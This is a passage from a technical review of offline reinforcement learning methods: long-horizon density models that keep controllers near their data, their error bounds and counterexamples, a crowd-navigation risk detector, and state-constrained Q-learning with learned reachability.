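The relabelling has a reasonable defence. Recording stops when the hopper falls, so the dataset contains no action taken from the fallen state. An exact LDM would give a very high value to any pair leading there, but a smooth density model could easily miss the gap. The new labels therefore arguably restore something that was already in the data. But we can't tell how much of the advantage came from lookahead and how much from the labels. Training G on the same labels with γ = 0 would be one way to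 find out. The target would then be max{E(s,a), 0}, which keeps the relabelled failures (as long as their labels are positive) and removes all lookahead.

The glucose task used no relabelling, and the LDM still performed best, so this result is the clearest evidence that the backup itself helps. The glucose system is also by far the smallest, with two state variables and one action.

Every task used a planning horizon of one step. The density constraint is weakest at this horizon because it checks only the action about to be taken. The corridor example proves that no fixed horizon is enough for every dataset, but it was constructed to make planners fail, and a hopper task may be less demanding. It is still unknown whether a density constraint checked over 10 or 20 steps would have matched the LDM.

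With a one-step horizon, G may also have helped with the task itself. The lander's reward is minus its distance from the pad, so planning one step ahead gives little incentive to slow down before landing. The recorded experts did slow down, and a constraint that keeps the lander close to their data over the whole descent would make it slow down too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from imitating good pilots. A dataset of bad landings would help separate this effect from the constraint's other benefits.

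### The discount factor

Kang and colleagues set the discount γ to 1, meaning no discount, for the hopper and the lunar lander, and to 0.9 for blood glucose. They also ran an ablation, an experiment that varies one component at a time, on the lunar lander only. It compared discounts of 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 under the density constraint, using three seeds. They therefore tested adding a discount to a task that had none in its main experiment, but not removing it from the glucose task, the only one that relied on it.

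A discount of γ = 0.9 makes a large difference to how early a controller is stopped. Suppose a controller approaches a pair with −log P = 3.912 through a series of familiar pairs, and the threshold is 2.996, as in the left-or-right example. Two steps before the pair, the discounted value is 3.169, which is above the threshold, so the controller is stopped. Three steps before it, the value is 2.852, and the controller may proceed. With γ = 0.99 the controller is stopped from up to 26 steps away, and with γ = 1 from any distance.

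For densities above 1, discounting is a form of caution because it counts densities in the far future as lower than they really are. The density of 1.596 from the bell-curve example, met ten steps ahead with γ = 0.9, counts as about 1.18. Kang and colleagues describe discounting this way, but the effect reverses below 1, where a sparse region looks denser the further away it is. Because the size of a continuous density depends on the units, measuring glucose or insulin in different units could change whether discounting makes the controller stricter or more lenient.

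Setting γ = 1 avoids these distortions, but the paper's general bound on estimation error requires γ below 1, and the bound for γ = 1 requires an extra condition on the system.

### A risk detector for robots in crowds

*Risk-Sensitive Mobile Robot Navigation in Crowded Environment via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) uses an LDM to decide when a robot crossing a space full of pedestrians should stop using its learned policy. That policy, trained with CQL, normally chooses among 81 velocities. When G for its chosen action reaches a threshold, a cautious hand-written policy takes over, which models pedestrians as repelling the robot and the goal as attracting it.

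The LDM in this system takes as input the internal features that the navigation policy computes from raw positions and speeds. The training data came from 500 simulated episodes with four pedestrians walking across a circle, and each test used another 500 episodes. The results below are for the same kind of crowd as in training.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
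| Learned policy alone | 78% | 18% | 13.40 s |
| Ensemble of learned policies | 85% | 12% | 13.17 s |
| Learned policy with LDM detector | 92% | 5% | 14.98 s |
| Cautious policy alone | 100% | 0% | 18.40 s |

The detector removed almost three quarters of the learned policy's collisions and added about a second and a half to the journey. The cautious policy, shown in the last row, never collided, whereas the combined system was faster but collided in one journey out of twenty. In a real crowd, the time saved would not justify that many collisions, although a stricter threshold can reduce them.

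With a different network for processing the scene, the learned policy alone collided in 67% of episodes. Adding the detector cut this to 21%, and a much stricter threshold cut it to 1%. But the average times were 19.43 and 18.93 seconds, and the cautious policy alone was faster and safer than either. An LDM trained on a policy's internal features seems to depend heavily on how good those features are. If the network gives an unfamiliar scene the same features as a familiar one, the detector cannot distinguish the two.

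Wu and colleagues also compared the LDM with a detector that hands over control when an ensemble of four learned policies disagrees. In crowds of four, the ensemble gave faster journeys at collision rates above 2%, and the LDM gave faster ones below that. In crowds of six, neither detector got below 2%, but the LDM reached that rate with shorter journey times. In crowds of eight, the LDM had far fewer collisions for a similar journey time. They suggest that the policies in the ensemble all get worse together when the crowd differs from the training data, which makes their disagreement less informative.

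This is encouraging for the LDM as a warning signal, but the LDM theorem does not cover the system, because it assumes a controller that keeps choosing actions with a low enough G and the cautious policy does not use G. That policy could steer the robot further from the data while keeping it clear of people. The tests were also easier than a real street would be, because the same collision-avoidance algorithm moved the simulated pedestrians in training and testing. Wu and colleagues regard the choice of threshold as an open problem.

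### Comparisons by other groups

Other researchers have adapted or cited LDMs more often than they have tested them against their own methods. In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) use a related condition to select prompts for an already trained agent. They describe their safety gains as analogous to those of LDMs but do not include an LDM among their baselines. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) learns a filter against unfamiliar states and compares it with filters based on imitation and on ensembles. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (2025) discusses LDMs as related work. The evidence that an LDM constraint beats a density constraint in planning therefore still comes mainly from the three 2022 tasks, of which only the glucose task did not use the relabelling.

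## How much of the guarantee survives estimation error

The theorem about invariant sets assumes an exact G, but a controller has to use a trained one. Kang and colleagues bound the error in a trained G in Proposition 8.2, then use that bound in Proposition 8.5 to derive a minimum density for future state-action pairs. This minimum is often too low to be useful, and one constant in both propositions needs a different definition.

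### Three sources of error

The first error comes from the density model. The propositions assume that E(s,a) is within ε_p of −log P(s,a) for every state-action pair, so ε_p = 0.1 means that estimated densities are within about 10% of the true ones. A flow can't meet this assumption where the true density is zero, because it gives every pair positive density, so E is finite where −log P is infinite.

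The appendix allows larger errors on a fraction δ_p of all state-action pairs and concludes that the guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ_p. That bound would be right for pairs drawn at random, but a planner searches for pairs that pass the constraint, and a pair is more likely to pass if E overestimates its density.

Fitting causes the second error. Write T for the LDM backup with E in place of −log P. Training starts from Ĝ₀ = E, and each of K rounds fits a new function Ĝ_{k+1} to TĜ_k. The fitting error is the worst average gap in any round,

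ε_ls = max over k of ‖Ĝ_{k+1} − TĜ_k‖_P,

where ‖g‖_P is the average of |g(s,a)| over pairs drawn from P.

The third error comes from the discount. With γ < 1, exact backups converge to

Ĝ*(s₀,a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of γᵗE(s_t,a_t),

which generally differs from the maximal LDM even if E is perfect.

Unlike the practical algorithm, this procedure finds the best next action exactly instead of relying on a learned policy, and it has no conservative penalty.

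### From an average error to a minimum density

Proposition 8.2 states that

‖Ĝ_K − Ĝ*‖_P ≤ R ε_ls/(1 − γ) + γᴷ‖E − Ĝ*‖_∞.

Here ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute value over all pairs, and R is a constant that Kang and colleagues call the recoverability of the system. The first term sums the fitting errors from successive rounds, each multiplied by γ once for every later round. The second term is the remaining influence of the starting point, and it vanishes as K grows.

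Proposition 8.5 takes the limit of large K and assumes that P gives probabilities to discrete pairs. If the controller takes an action a₀ with Ĝ(s₀,a₀) ≤ −log c, then for every t some sequence of later actions achieves

log P(s_t,a_t) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ log c − γ⁻ᵗ R ε_ls exp(ε_p)/(c(1 − γ)) − ε_p.

Dividing by c converts an average error into an error at one pair. An average error of 0.001 could come entirely from one pair, and if that pair has probability 0.05, the error there is 0.02. The proof can divide by roughly c because it first replaces Ĝ with the larger of Ĝ and E, which ensures that the first pair has probability at least c·exp(−ε_p).

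If c = 0.05, γ = 0.99, R = 10, ε_ls = 0.001 and ε_p = 0, the fitting term at step 0 is 10 × 0.001/(0.05 × 0.01) = 20 nats, where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. This lowers the minimum density by a factor of almost 500 million, from 0.05 to about 10⁻¹⁰. The result is needlessly pessimistic at step 0, because the proof has already shown that the first pair has a probability of at least 0.05, but the proof has no such bound for later steps. Keeping the term to 1 nat at step 0 would require a fitting error of 0.00005.

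The appendix also bounds ε_ls. For n transitions, the main term is 12 E_max √L/√n, where E_max is the largest value of E on pairs with positive density and L is a logarithm that grows with the number of candidate functions. With E_max = 10 and L = 100, which is generous for a neural network, guaranteeing a fitting error of 0.001 would take about 1.4 trillion transitions, and the hopper dataset has 8.5 million. Bounds of this type tend to be very loose for neural networks, so the real error may be much smaller, but the theory doesn't prove that it is.

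The restriction to discrete pairs matters too, because all three experimental tasks have continuous states and actions. A single point then has zero probability, so a bound on the average error doesn't limit the error at that point. Kang and colleagues instead bound only the volume of the region where the density is at least c and the error is large. (The first term of their volume bound should also be divided by c.) A small volume helps, but a planner could still steer into that region.

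### What the discount gives away

Even with perfect fitting, the factor γ⁻ᵗ lowers the guaranteed density over time. The table uses c = 0.05, and its density columns ignore fitting error. The last column gives the fitting term for R = 10 and ε_ls = 0.001 without the γ⁻ᵗ factor, which also makes this term grow over time.

| γ | Minimum density after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 300 steps | Fitting term at step 0 |
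|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 2 nats |
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 20 nats |
| 0.999 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 200 nats |

Moving γ closer to 1 slows the decay but increases the fitting term. At γ = 0.99, the guaranteed density by step 300 is 3 × 10⁻²⁷, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a dataset of realistic size, so the guarantee is effectively useless by then.

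The decay reflects how a discounted LDM actually behaves. At γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 2.996, a dip to density 0.02 rules out an action only if the dip is at most 26 steps away. Suppose a 30-step corridor has no exits, has density 0.06 throughout, and ends at such a dip. The controller may enter because the dip's discounted value at the entrance is 2.894, which is below the threshold. Four steps later the value is 3.012, and the controller has no permitted action left. A discounted LDM can therefore fail to account for distant dips, much as a planner with a fixed horizon can.

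(These have to be densities of continuous states. At most 20 discrete pairs can have a probability of 0.05 or more, so a discrete system that stays among them for longer than 20 steps has repeated a pair, and it can go on repeating it forever.)

Densities above 1 cause the opposite problem. If E is bounded, γᵗE tends to zero over time, so the maximum that defines Ĝ* can't be negative. But any threshold c above 1 requires a negative G, so an exactly computed discounted LDM permits no actions, even in the densest part of the data.

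Setting γ = 1 removes both effects, but the fitting errors then no longer shrink from round to round. Kang and colleagues therefore add a condition: after more than K_fin steps, however the controller acts, the system must be in states where E and the LDM differ by at most ε_fin. The minimum density then becomes

log P(s_t,a_t) ≥ log c − (R K_fin ε_ls + ε_fin) exp(ε_p)/c − ε_p,

which does not fall with time. With the same numbers as before, ε_fin = 0 and K_fin = 5, the loss is 1 nat, and a density of 0.018 is guaranteed forever. With K_fin = 100 the loss is 20 nats, as it was at γ = 0.99.

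The left-or-right example meets the condition because after one step the system is at a pair where G equals −log P. But suppose state R had a second action that led back to s₀. The controller could then circle any number of times before going left, and at the pair (s₀, left) G exceeds −log P by 2.303. No K_fin would work unless ε_fin were at least 2.303, which would loosen the bound by 46 nats at c = 0.05. That would make the bound useless, even though going left is no more dangerous than before. The condition suits systems that settle down whatever the controller does.

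### Recoverability, as printed and as used

The preprint defines recoverability as

R = sup of P(s_T,a_T)/P(s₀,a₀),

where the supremum (the smallest upper bound) covers all starting pairs with positive density, all times T ≥ 0 and all action sequences. R is therefore large if the system can move from a sparse region to a dense one, and Kang and colleagues explain it in those terms.

The proof needs the reverse inequality, P(s₀,a₀) ≤ R·P(s_t,a_t), which limits how far density can fall. It has to bound an error that reaches a starting pair from t steps ahead. The average over starting pairs weights this error by P(s₀,a₀), while the fitting error at the later pair is weighted by P(s_t,a_t), and replacing the first weight with the second requires the inequality. The paper's wording is inconsistent, because it defines a one-step version, r, by the same kind of ratio as R but describes r as how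 much the density can decrease.

The proceedings page for Kang and colleagues' paper lists no correction. The counterexamples below are not from the literature, but they are short enough to check by hand.

Suppose a state-action pair A has probability 0.99 and leads to a pair B, which has probability 0.01 and leads back to itself. Each state has one action, γ = 0.9 and E is exact. Density never rises, so the printed R is 1. Now suppose every round fits A perfectly but overshoots by a small amount δ at B.

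1. The fitting error ε_ls is 0.01δ, because B has a weight of 0.01.
2. For large K, Proposition 8.2 gives a bound of 1 × 0.01δ/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1δ.
3. At B, the correct value is −log 0.01 = 4.605 and the fitted value is 4.605 + δ.
4. At A, the backup takes 0.9 times the value at B, so the error there is 0.9δ.
5. The average error is 0.99 × 0.9δ + 0.01 × δ, or about 0.9δ.

The true error is nine times the bound. If the fits undershoot at B, the error is the same size but dangerous, because it makes A look more familiar than it should.

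Inverting the ratio gives R = 0.99/0.01 = 99, which is large enough here. Inverting it is not enough in general, because the proof also assumes that different starting pairs never lead to the same later pair. If we replace A with 50 pairs, each with probability 0.0198 and all leading to B, density falls by a factor of only 1.98, and the inverted ratio gives a bound of about 0.2δ. The backup still passes 0.9δ to each of the 50 pairs, so the average error is still about 0.9δ.

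Both problems disappear if we compare whole distributions instead of single trajectories. Draw the starting pair from P, let the system run for t steps, and let P_t(x) be the probability that it is then at pair x. Define

C = sup of P_t(x)/P(x)

over all t, all pairs x and all the ways of choosing actions that the proof may need. The proof then works with C in place of R. In both examples all the probability ends up at B, so C = 1/0.01 = 100 and the bound is 10δ. This is valid but loose, because it adds up the errors of all the rounds. At B, the maximum in the backup discards the inherited error each time.

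### A coverage condition

C closely resembles the concentrability coefficient in offline reinforcement learning theory. Jiang and Xie define it as the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. Like C, it converts an average error on the data into an average error on the pairs the policy visits. For methods that fit one function after another, the data must cover the policy's distribution at each time step separately, as C also requires. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a similar assumption about state-action distributions several steps ahead, and derives it from coverage of a single step.

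Munos introduced the first such coefficient in 2003, according to *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021). The same paper describes Chen and Jiang's 2019 proof that some restriction on the dynamics is necessary to learn with a reasonable amount of data. A better proof could probably improve the constants in Proposition 8.2, but it is unlikely to remove the need for coverage.

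How demanding C is depends on which actions it has to include. The proof uses the action that minimises G, sometimes with the exact values and sometimes with the fitted ones. The location of the fitted minimum is not known in advance. If it can fall on an action missing from the data, C is infinite because P is zero there.

In the corridor from the counterexample to fixed-horizon planning, the data contain no step to the left from state 3. Suppose that every fit is perfect on the recorded pairs but gives this unrecorded step a value of 0. This mistake adds nothing to the fitting error, because P is zero there, so ε_ls = 0. The undiscounted backup then gives the last step of the corridor, the action +1 at state 2, a value of 2.079 instead of 6.685. The backup carries the error to the start, so with a threshold of 1/8 the controller is allowed to walk right. Kang and colleagues state that a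 learned LDM avoids this walk if the fitting and density errors are small enough, but here the walk is allowed even though both errors are zero.

Taking the larger of Ĝ and E after every round would prevent this mistake if the density model assigns a low density to the unrecorded action. The proof takes the larger value only once, at the end.

Theorists distinguish all-policy coverage, where the data must cover every policy under consideration, from single-policy coverage, where covering one good policy is enough. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the single-policy condition as substantially weaker, since all-policy coverage demands highly exploratory data. In some problems, no dataset can provide all-policy coverage. In Jiang and Xie's example, the states form a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to a different leaf. Two actions and 20 steps produce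 more than a million leaves, so any data distribution must give some leaf a probability below one in a million.

The current LDM analysis needs something close to all-policy coverage, which is awkward for a method meant to cope with gaps in the data. Coverage holds along the futures that an LDM should protect, because a pair with probability at least c has a ratio P_t(x)/P(x) of at most 1/c, which is 20 for c = 0.05. The problem is with futures that a fitted function might wrongly rate as familiar. Jiang and Xie show that pessimistic algorithms, which optimise a lower estimate of each policy's reward, need only single-policy coverage. The conservative penalty in LDM training is similarly pessimistic, so a similar theorem might be possible, but the analysis in Proposition 8.2 does not include the penalty.

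Accurate estimation requires a suitable family of functions as well as coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) proves that a bounded concentrability coefficient is not enough for efficient policy evaluation, even if the family contains the correct value function. Methods that fit repeatedly usually also assume that the backup of any function in the family is in the family. For LDMs, the appendix includes any failure of this assumption in its bound on ε_ls. A larger network does not necessarily help, because it must also represent the backups of more functions.

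These requirements still apply with the one-step constant r. It gives the bound ε_ls/(1 − rγ) for large K, but only if γ < 1/r. With the repaired definition, r is 100 in the example of A and B, so γ would have to be below 0.01.

### The bound for a density-constrained planner

For comparison, Kang and colleagues derive a similar result, Proposition C.8, for a planner that checks E at each of the next H steps. It assumes that E changes by at most L_E per unit of distance, that the dynamics stretch the distance between two states by at most L_f per step, and that the learned model's error is at most ε_f/P(s,a). For t ≤ H, some sequence of actions then achieves

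log P(s_t,a_t) ≥ log c − L_E ε_f (1 + L_f + … + L_f^(t−1)) exp(ε_p)/c − ε_p.

Beyond H, the bound is minus infinity. The system might still stay within the data, but the constraint doesn't ensure it, and in the corridor example the data runs out immediately.

Within the horizon, this bound can be better than the one for LDMs. With L_E = 1, L_f = 1.1, ε_f = 0.001, c = 0.05 and ε_p = 0, the loss after 10 steps is 0.32 nats, which leaves a density of 0.036. Under the earlier assumptions, the LDM bound at step 10 is about 10⁻¹¹. We can't rank the methods from these calculations because they assume different kinds of error, but they show that the LDM's advantage is beyond the horizon.

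A longer plan extends the density bound only up to a point, because the model errors compound. With the same numbers, the loss is 1.1 nats at 20 steps and 23 nats at 50. The LDM bound avoids this because it does not involve the learned dynamics model, but the coverage coefficient weakens it, as does the decay over time when γ < 1. Only the undiscounted version gives a minimum density that holds for as long as the task continues.

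Kang and colleagues also convert their density bound into a bound on over-optimism, the gap between the discounted reward the controller planned for and the reward it receives. They assume that the model's error in predicting reward is at most ε_r/√P(s,a). The resulting formula fails when the model is accurate. For ε_r = 0.01, c = 0.5, γ = 0.99, 100 steps and no other errors, it gives an upper bound of −451 on the absolute gap, which cannot be negative. The derivation replaces 1/√x with 1 − log x, where x = P(s,a)/ε_r², and this gives an upper bound only for x between about 0.08 and 1. An accurate model has a small ε_r, which makes x large.

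A simpler argument avoids the problem. If the density stays at 0.05 or above, the error in each step's reward is at most 0.01/√0.05 = 0.045. Over 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the error in the discounted total is at most 2.8, while rewards between 0 and 1 could add up to 63. This argument requires a density bound that holds at every step, which the discounted LDM does not provide.

### When no action passes

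The dynamics condition ensures that a controller that starts with a permitted action will have one at every later step, but Ĝ, the fitted estimate of G, may not satisfy it. The density condition is easier to restore. Taking the larger of Ĝ and E is enough, up to the error of the density model. The dynamics condition is harder because it compares values at two successive states, and the fit may be too low at one and too high at the other.

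Suppose every fitted value is within 0.1 of the true value and the threshold is 2.996. The controller accepts an action with a fitted value of 2.95 and a true value of 3.05. At the next state, the best action also has a true value of 3.05, but its fitted value is 3.15, so the constraint rejects it and every other action. The controller is then stuck, even though the system could have stayed at densities of 0.047 or more forever. An error of this size would hardly matter if it affected only the density.

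Starting with a safety margin helps only for a while, because the lowest available fitted value can rise by up to 0.2 at each step. If the first action has a fitted value of at most 2.796, some action at the next state is sure to pass, but that single step can use up the whole margin.

The maximal LDM makes this problem more likely because it assigns the same value to every pair on the way to the least familiar one. On the safe left-hand path of the corridor example, every pair has a true value of 2.079, equal to the threshold. An overestimate of even 0.001 at any of these pairs rules out the path.

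Discounting can have the same effect even without fitting error. The discounted backup ensures only that some next action has a value of at most Ĝ*(s,a)/γ, so a positive value may rise by about 1% per step at γ = 0.99. Han and colleagues learn an LDM with a discounted backup and use it to define an invariant set. They state that G cannot increase under the greedy policy, which is true of a function that satisfies the LDM conditions. But training with a discounted backup does not ensure that the learned function satisfies them, so someone would have to check that separately.

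Kang and colleagues note that each new permitted action renews the guarantee of Proposition 8.5. When no action is permitted, the guarantee is not renewed, and the controller follows the fallback policy. Neither proposition shows that this policy will bring the system back to a state with a permitted action.

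## Restricting a policy to dataset states it can reach

An LDM permits an action only if the action is well represented in the data for the current state and can be followed indefinitely by states and actions that are also well represented. This can exclude useful actions. For example, a car can often get from one well-recorded position to another with a steering angle that nobody used there. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2025) instead lets the policy take any action that leads to a state in the dataset, even if the action itself was not recorded.

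### Recorded actions and recorded states

Most offline methods are batch-constrained, meaning they keep to state-action pairs in or near the dataset. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proposed this in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* after training two agents together on the same stream of transitions. Both agents used the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial because it could not correct its estimates by trying the actions whose values it overestimated.

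Their remedy for small problems, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL), estimates Q(s,a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For a recorded transition from s to s' with reward r, the update is

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a')],

where α is a step size between 0 and 1 and the maximum covers only actions recorded at s'. (The discount γ here scales down future rewards, whereas in the LDM backup it scales down future values of −log P.)

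In a deterministic environment, one recording of a state-action pair shows where it leads, so BCQL can exactly evaluate any policy that uses only recorded pairs. But it can switch from one recorded trajectory to another only at a state they share. Suppose one trajectory runs from A to B to C, and a better one passes through D, which is one step from B. If the dataset contains no transition from B to D, BCQL cannot switch to the better trajectory from B.

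State-constrained learning allows the move from B to D if D is one-step reachable from B. Hepburn and colleagues define s' as reachable from s if some single action leads from s to s' with probability 1. They then estimate values with a function introduced by Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Q(s, s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*. This function, Q(s,s'), is the value of moving from s to s' and acting optimally afterwards. The update for state-constrained Q-learning (SCQL) is

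Q(s,s') ← (1 − α)Q(s,s') + α[r(s,s') + γ max over s'' of Q(s',s'')],

where s'' must be in the dataset and reachable from s'. The policy moves to the reachable dataset state with the highest Q(s,s'). An inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and returns an action that connects them, supplies the action.

SCQL in effect solves a reduced version of the environment called the state-constrained decision process. This process keeps every possible single-action move between dataset states and sends any state outside the dataset to an artificial terminal state. BCQL solves a smaller process that contains only the moves recorded in the dataset.

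### What the theorems establish

Hepburn and colleagues list four assumptions: the environment is deterministic, rewards are bounded, the initial values of Q are finite, and 0 ≤ γ < 1. They also assume that the reward depends only on s and s', so two actions that lead from s to the same s' must earn the same reward. The theory also requires knowing which dataset states can be reached from which others and what reward each move earns, including moves that are not in the dataset.

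Under these assumptions, SCQL converges to the optimal values of the state-constrained process if it keeps updating every permitted move. When α = 1, any error in an update comes from the maximum, because the reward is exact. If the Q values are each off by at most Δ, their maximum is too, and the update multiplies that error by γ. One round of updates over all permitted moves therefore shrinks the largest error from Δ to at most γΔ. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 459 rounds.

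A further theorem shows that SCQL's policy is never worse than BCQL's from any dataset state. Every recorded transition is a possible move between two dataset states, so SCQL can make every move that BCQL can, and usually others. Adding options cannot lower the value of the best choice. If there are no extra moves, the two algorithms have the same optimal policy.

According to the last theorem, SCQL finds the optimal policy of the original environment if the dataset contains every state, because the state constraint then excludes nothing. Hepburn and colleagues compare the minimum dataset sizes as |S| for SCQL and |S| × |A| for BCQL, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a maze with 57 cells and four actions, SCQL would need 57 states and BCQL would need 228 state-action pairs. The comparison somewhat overstates BCQL's requirement, since BCQL needs only the optimal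 pair at each state, although nobody can tell in advance which pairs those are. It also leaves out the reachability information that SCQL uses to determine where unrecorded actions lead.

Q(s,s') depends on deterministic dynamics, because the maximum treats the next state as something the controller can choose. Edwards and colleagues explain that in a random environment, the function gives the value of getting the best possible outcome from every chance event. In a grid where the agent's moves were completely random, the learned values were similar to those for a grid without randomness. Hepburn and colleagues suggest extending reachability to the most likely next state of an action. This could still be very optimistic, because if each intended move succeeds 51% of the time, ten in a row succeed about 0.1% of the time.

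### The maze

Hepburn and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent can move left, right, up or down. It receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 10 for reaching the goal. The dataset contains four recorded walks covering 57 cells, and only a few of those cells have more than one recorded action.

BCQL reaches the goal from 11 of the 57 cells, the same number as a policy that copies the recordings. SCQL reaches it from all 57 because it can cross from one recorded walk to another wherever the two pass through neighbouring cells.

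However, Hepburn and colleagues gave SCQL a rule that each cell is reachable from its four neighbours. This assumption determined where untried moves lead, so the dataset supplied only the list of cells. With that rule and a known goal, the task amounts to finding shortest paths through the recorded cells. BCQL had no such rule, so the result of 57 against 11 reflects the extra information as well as the algorithm.

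The rule counts wall cells as reachable. This does no harm here because no recorded walk entered a wall, so the dataset contains no wall cells. If the walls were thin lines between cells, the rule would connect recorded cells on opposite sides of a wall, and SCQL would send the agent into the wall.

An appendix extends reachability to two steps, where the middle state may be outside the dataset. In a maze with sparser recordings, one-step SCQL cannot reach the goal from every recorded cell, but a two-step version can. Hepburn and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of the dynamics for this example. With a learned model, the second step would start from a predicted state that may have no data.

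### When the best state is the end of a recording

The theorems compare values but do not guarantee that the policy can stay in the dataset forever. It may fail to do so because recordings end. The following example is not from the literature, but it is easy to check by hand.

Suppose a dataset contains two recordings. One goes from S to B, where the system can stay. Every move to B, including staying there, earns a reward of 1. The other recording goes from X to E and ends there, for instance because it reached a time limit. Moving to E earns 12. An action that nobody tried at S also leads to E, but no action at E leads to a dataset state.

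With γ = 0.9, staying at B forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so Q(S,B) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. To compute Q(S,E), SCQL takes a maximum over the dataset states reachable from E, but there are none. If the missing maximum is treated as 0, then Q(S,E) = 12, and the policy goes to E.

The environment doesn't stop at E, though. If every later step outside the dataset gives a reward of −1, the true value of going to E is 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3. BCQL goes to B, the only recorded choice at S, and earns 10. SCQL is therefore worse than BCQL, even though the environment is deterministic and the other three listed assumptions hold. The theorem is about the state-constrained process, which here does not match the real environment.

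Fujimoto and colleagues' coherence condition rules this out. A dataset is coherent if every recorded next state is itself in the dataset, unless it is terminal. This excludes E only if "in the dataset" means that the dataset also contains a transition starting from that state. Under that reading, data collected in trajectories are coherent only if each trajectory ends in a terminal state or in one that has a recorded continuation, although Fujimoto and colleagues say such data satisfy the condition trivially. Hepburn and colleagues do not assume coherence. If a dataset is coherent, every non-terminal dataset state has at least one reachable dataset successor, its recorded one, so an exact SCQL policy can stay in the dataset until the task ends.

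Few datasets for continuous systems are likely to meet this condition, because a recording that stops at a time limit will almost never end in exactly the same state as one elsewhere in the data. If a dataset contains 1,000 such recordings of 1,000 steps each, only about one state in a thousand is the end of a recording. But a learner that overestimates the value of those states will steer towards them.

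If we know exactly which moves are possible, we can repair the dataset before training by deleting every non-terminal state that has no reachable successor in the dataset, then repeating until nothing changes. In the example, this removes E, then X, whose only successor was E. It leaves S and B, and the policy goes to B. For a task that never terminates, what remains is the viability kernel of the dataset states, the largest control-invariant subset. (Learning viable sets from transitions is a subject in its own right, as in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).)

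*RAVL* addresses a related "edge-of-reach" problem in methods that generate extra training data by running a learned model.

### StaCQ: learning which states are reachable

Real robots have no known reachability rule like the maze's, so StaCQ, the neural-network version of SCQL, estimates reachability using two kinds of model trained on the dataset. The forward model f predicts the next state from a state and an action, and the inverse model I predicts the action from two successive states. Hepburn and colleagues train seven forward models and three inverse models, and average the predictions within each kind.

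To find the dataset states reachable from a state s, StaCQ proceeds as follows:

1. It draws random actions and uses f to predict where each leads from s. The lowest and highest predictions in each dimension define a box.
2. It selects the dataset states inside the box, which avoids comparing s with the whole dataset.
3. For each candidate ŝ, it predicts the action I(s,ŝ) that should lead there.
4. It predicts the result of that action, f(s, I(s,ŝ)), and accepts ŝ if the result is within ε of ŝ in every dimension.

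The experiments use ε = 0.1 and measure the difference as a fraction of the box's width, so the predicted landing point can miss the target by up to 10% of the width in each dimension. Even with perfect models, the policy may therefore arrive near a dataset state rather than exactly on it.

The check comes from Edwards and colleagues, who trained a network to output valuable next states. Without the check, the network output states that no single action could reach, including some far outside the grid, and it failed all of their simulated robot tasks. StaCQ considers only states from the dataset, so its candidates are always real, but moving to one may still be impossible.

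The rest of StaCQ follows the theory loosely. It trains Q(s,ŝ) on dataset states and their estimated reachable successors, and another network predicts the rewards of unrecorded moves. In its update, StaCQ takes the policy's action at ŝ and uses the value of the state that f predicts will follow. That state may be outside the dataset, whereas the theoretical update uses the best dataset state reachable from ŝ.

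The policy's own constraint is soft as well. Let ŝ now be the reachable dataset state with the highest value. The policy π learns to minimise

−λQ(s, f(s,π(s))) + ‖f(s,π(s)) − ŝ‖²,

where λ sets the weight of value against closeness to ŝ. (Both versions of the paper print a plus sign before λQ, which would train the policy to seek low values.)

This still allows the policy to depart from dataset states. Suppose the predicted next state is a distance d beyond ŝ, in a direction where Q rises by g per unit of distance. The loss is then d² − λgd plus a constant, and is lowest at d = λg/2. With λ = 1 and g = 0.4, training moves the policy toward a point 0.2 beyond the dataset state. If Q rises there only because the network extrapolates badly, the penalty limits the departure but doesn't prevent it.

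StaCQ trains its policy only at dataset states, so the policy isn't specifically trained to return to the data after leaving it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* with SCAS, which steers an agent that has left the dataset back towards high-value states inside it.

### How two models can agree on an impossible move

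The reachability test checks only whether the forward and inverse models agree with each other, so a transition that isn't in the dataset can pass even if both models are wrong about it.

For example, a robot might move around a floor with a long, thin wall along the line x = 0. Each action is a displacement of up to 1 in each direction, and the robot stays where it is if the wall blocks its path. In the recordings, the robot wanders on both sides of the wall but never touches it, so every recorded transition perfectly fits the forward model f(s,a) = s + a and the inverse model I(s,s') = s' − s.

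The next test is whether the recorded position (0.3, 0) is reachable from (−0.3, 0), on the other side of the wall. The inverse model returns the action (0.6, 0), and the forward model predicts that this action leads to exactly (0.3, 0), so the move passes. In reality, the robot stays at (−0.3, 0), and a deterministic policy will try the same impossible move at every step.

Reducing ε would not help because the disagreement is already zero. Training more models might not help either, since they would all fit the same data and could all extrapolate in the same way. (StaCQ averages its models in any case, so it does not use their disagreement as a warning.)

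The data would be identical if the wall had an open doorway at that point but the robot had never used it. No method can tell the two cases apart from these recordings alone, so every method has to make an assumption. StaCQ in effect assumes that its models extrapolate correctly.

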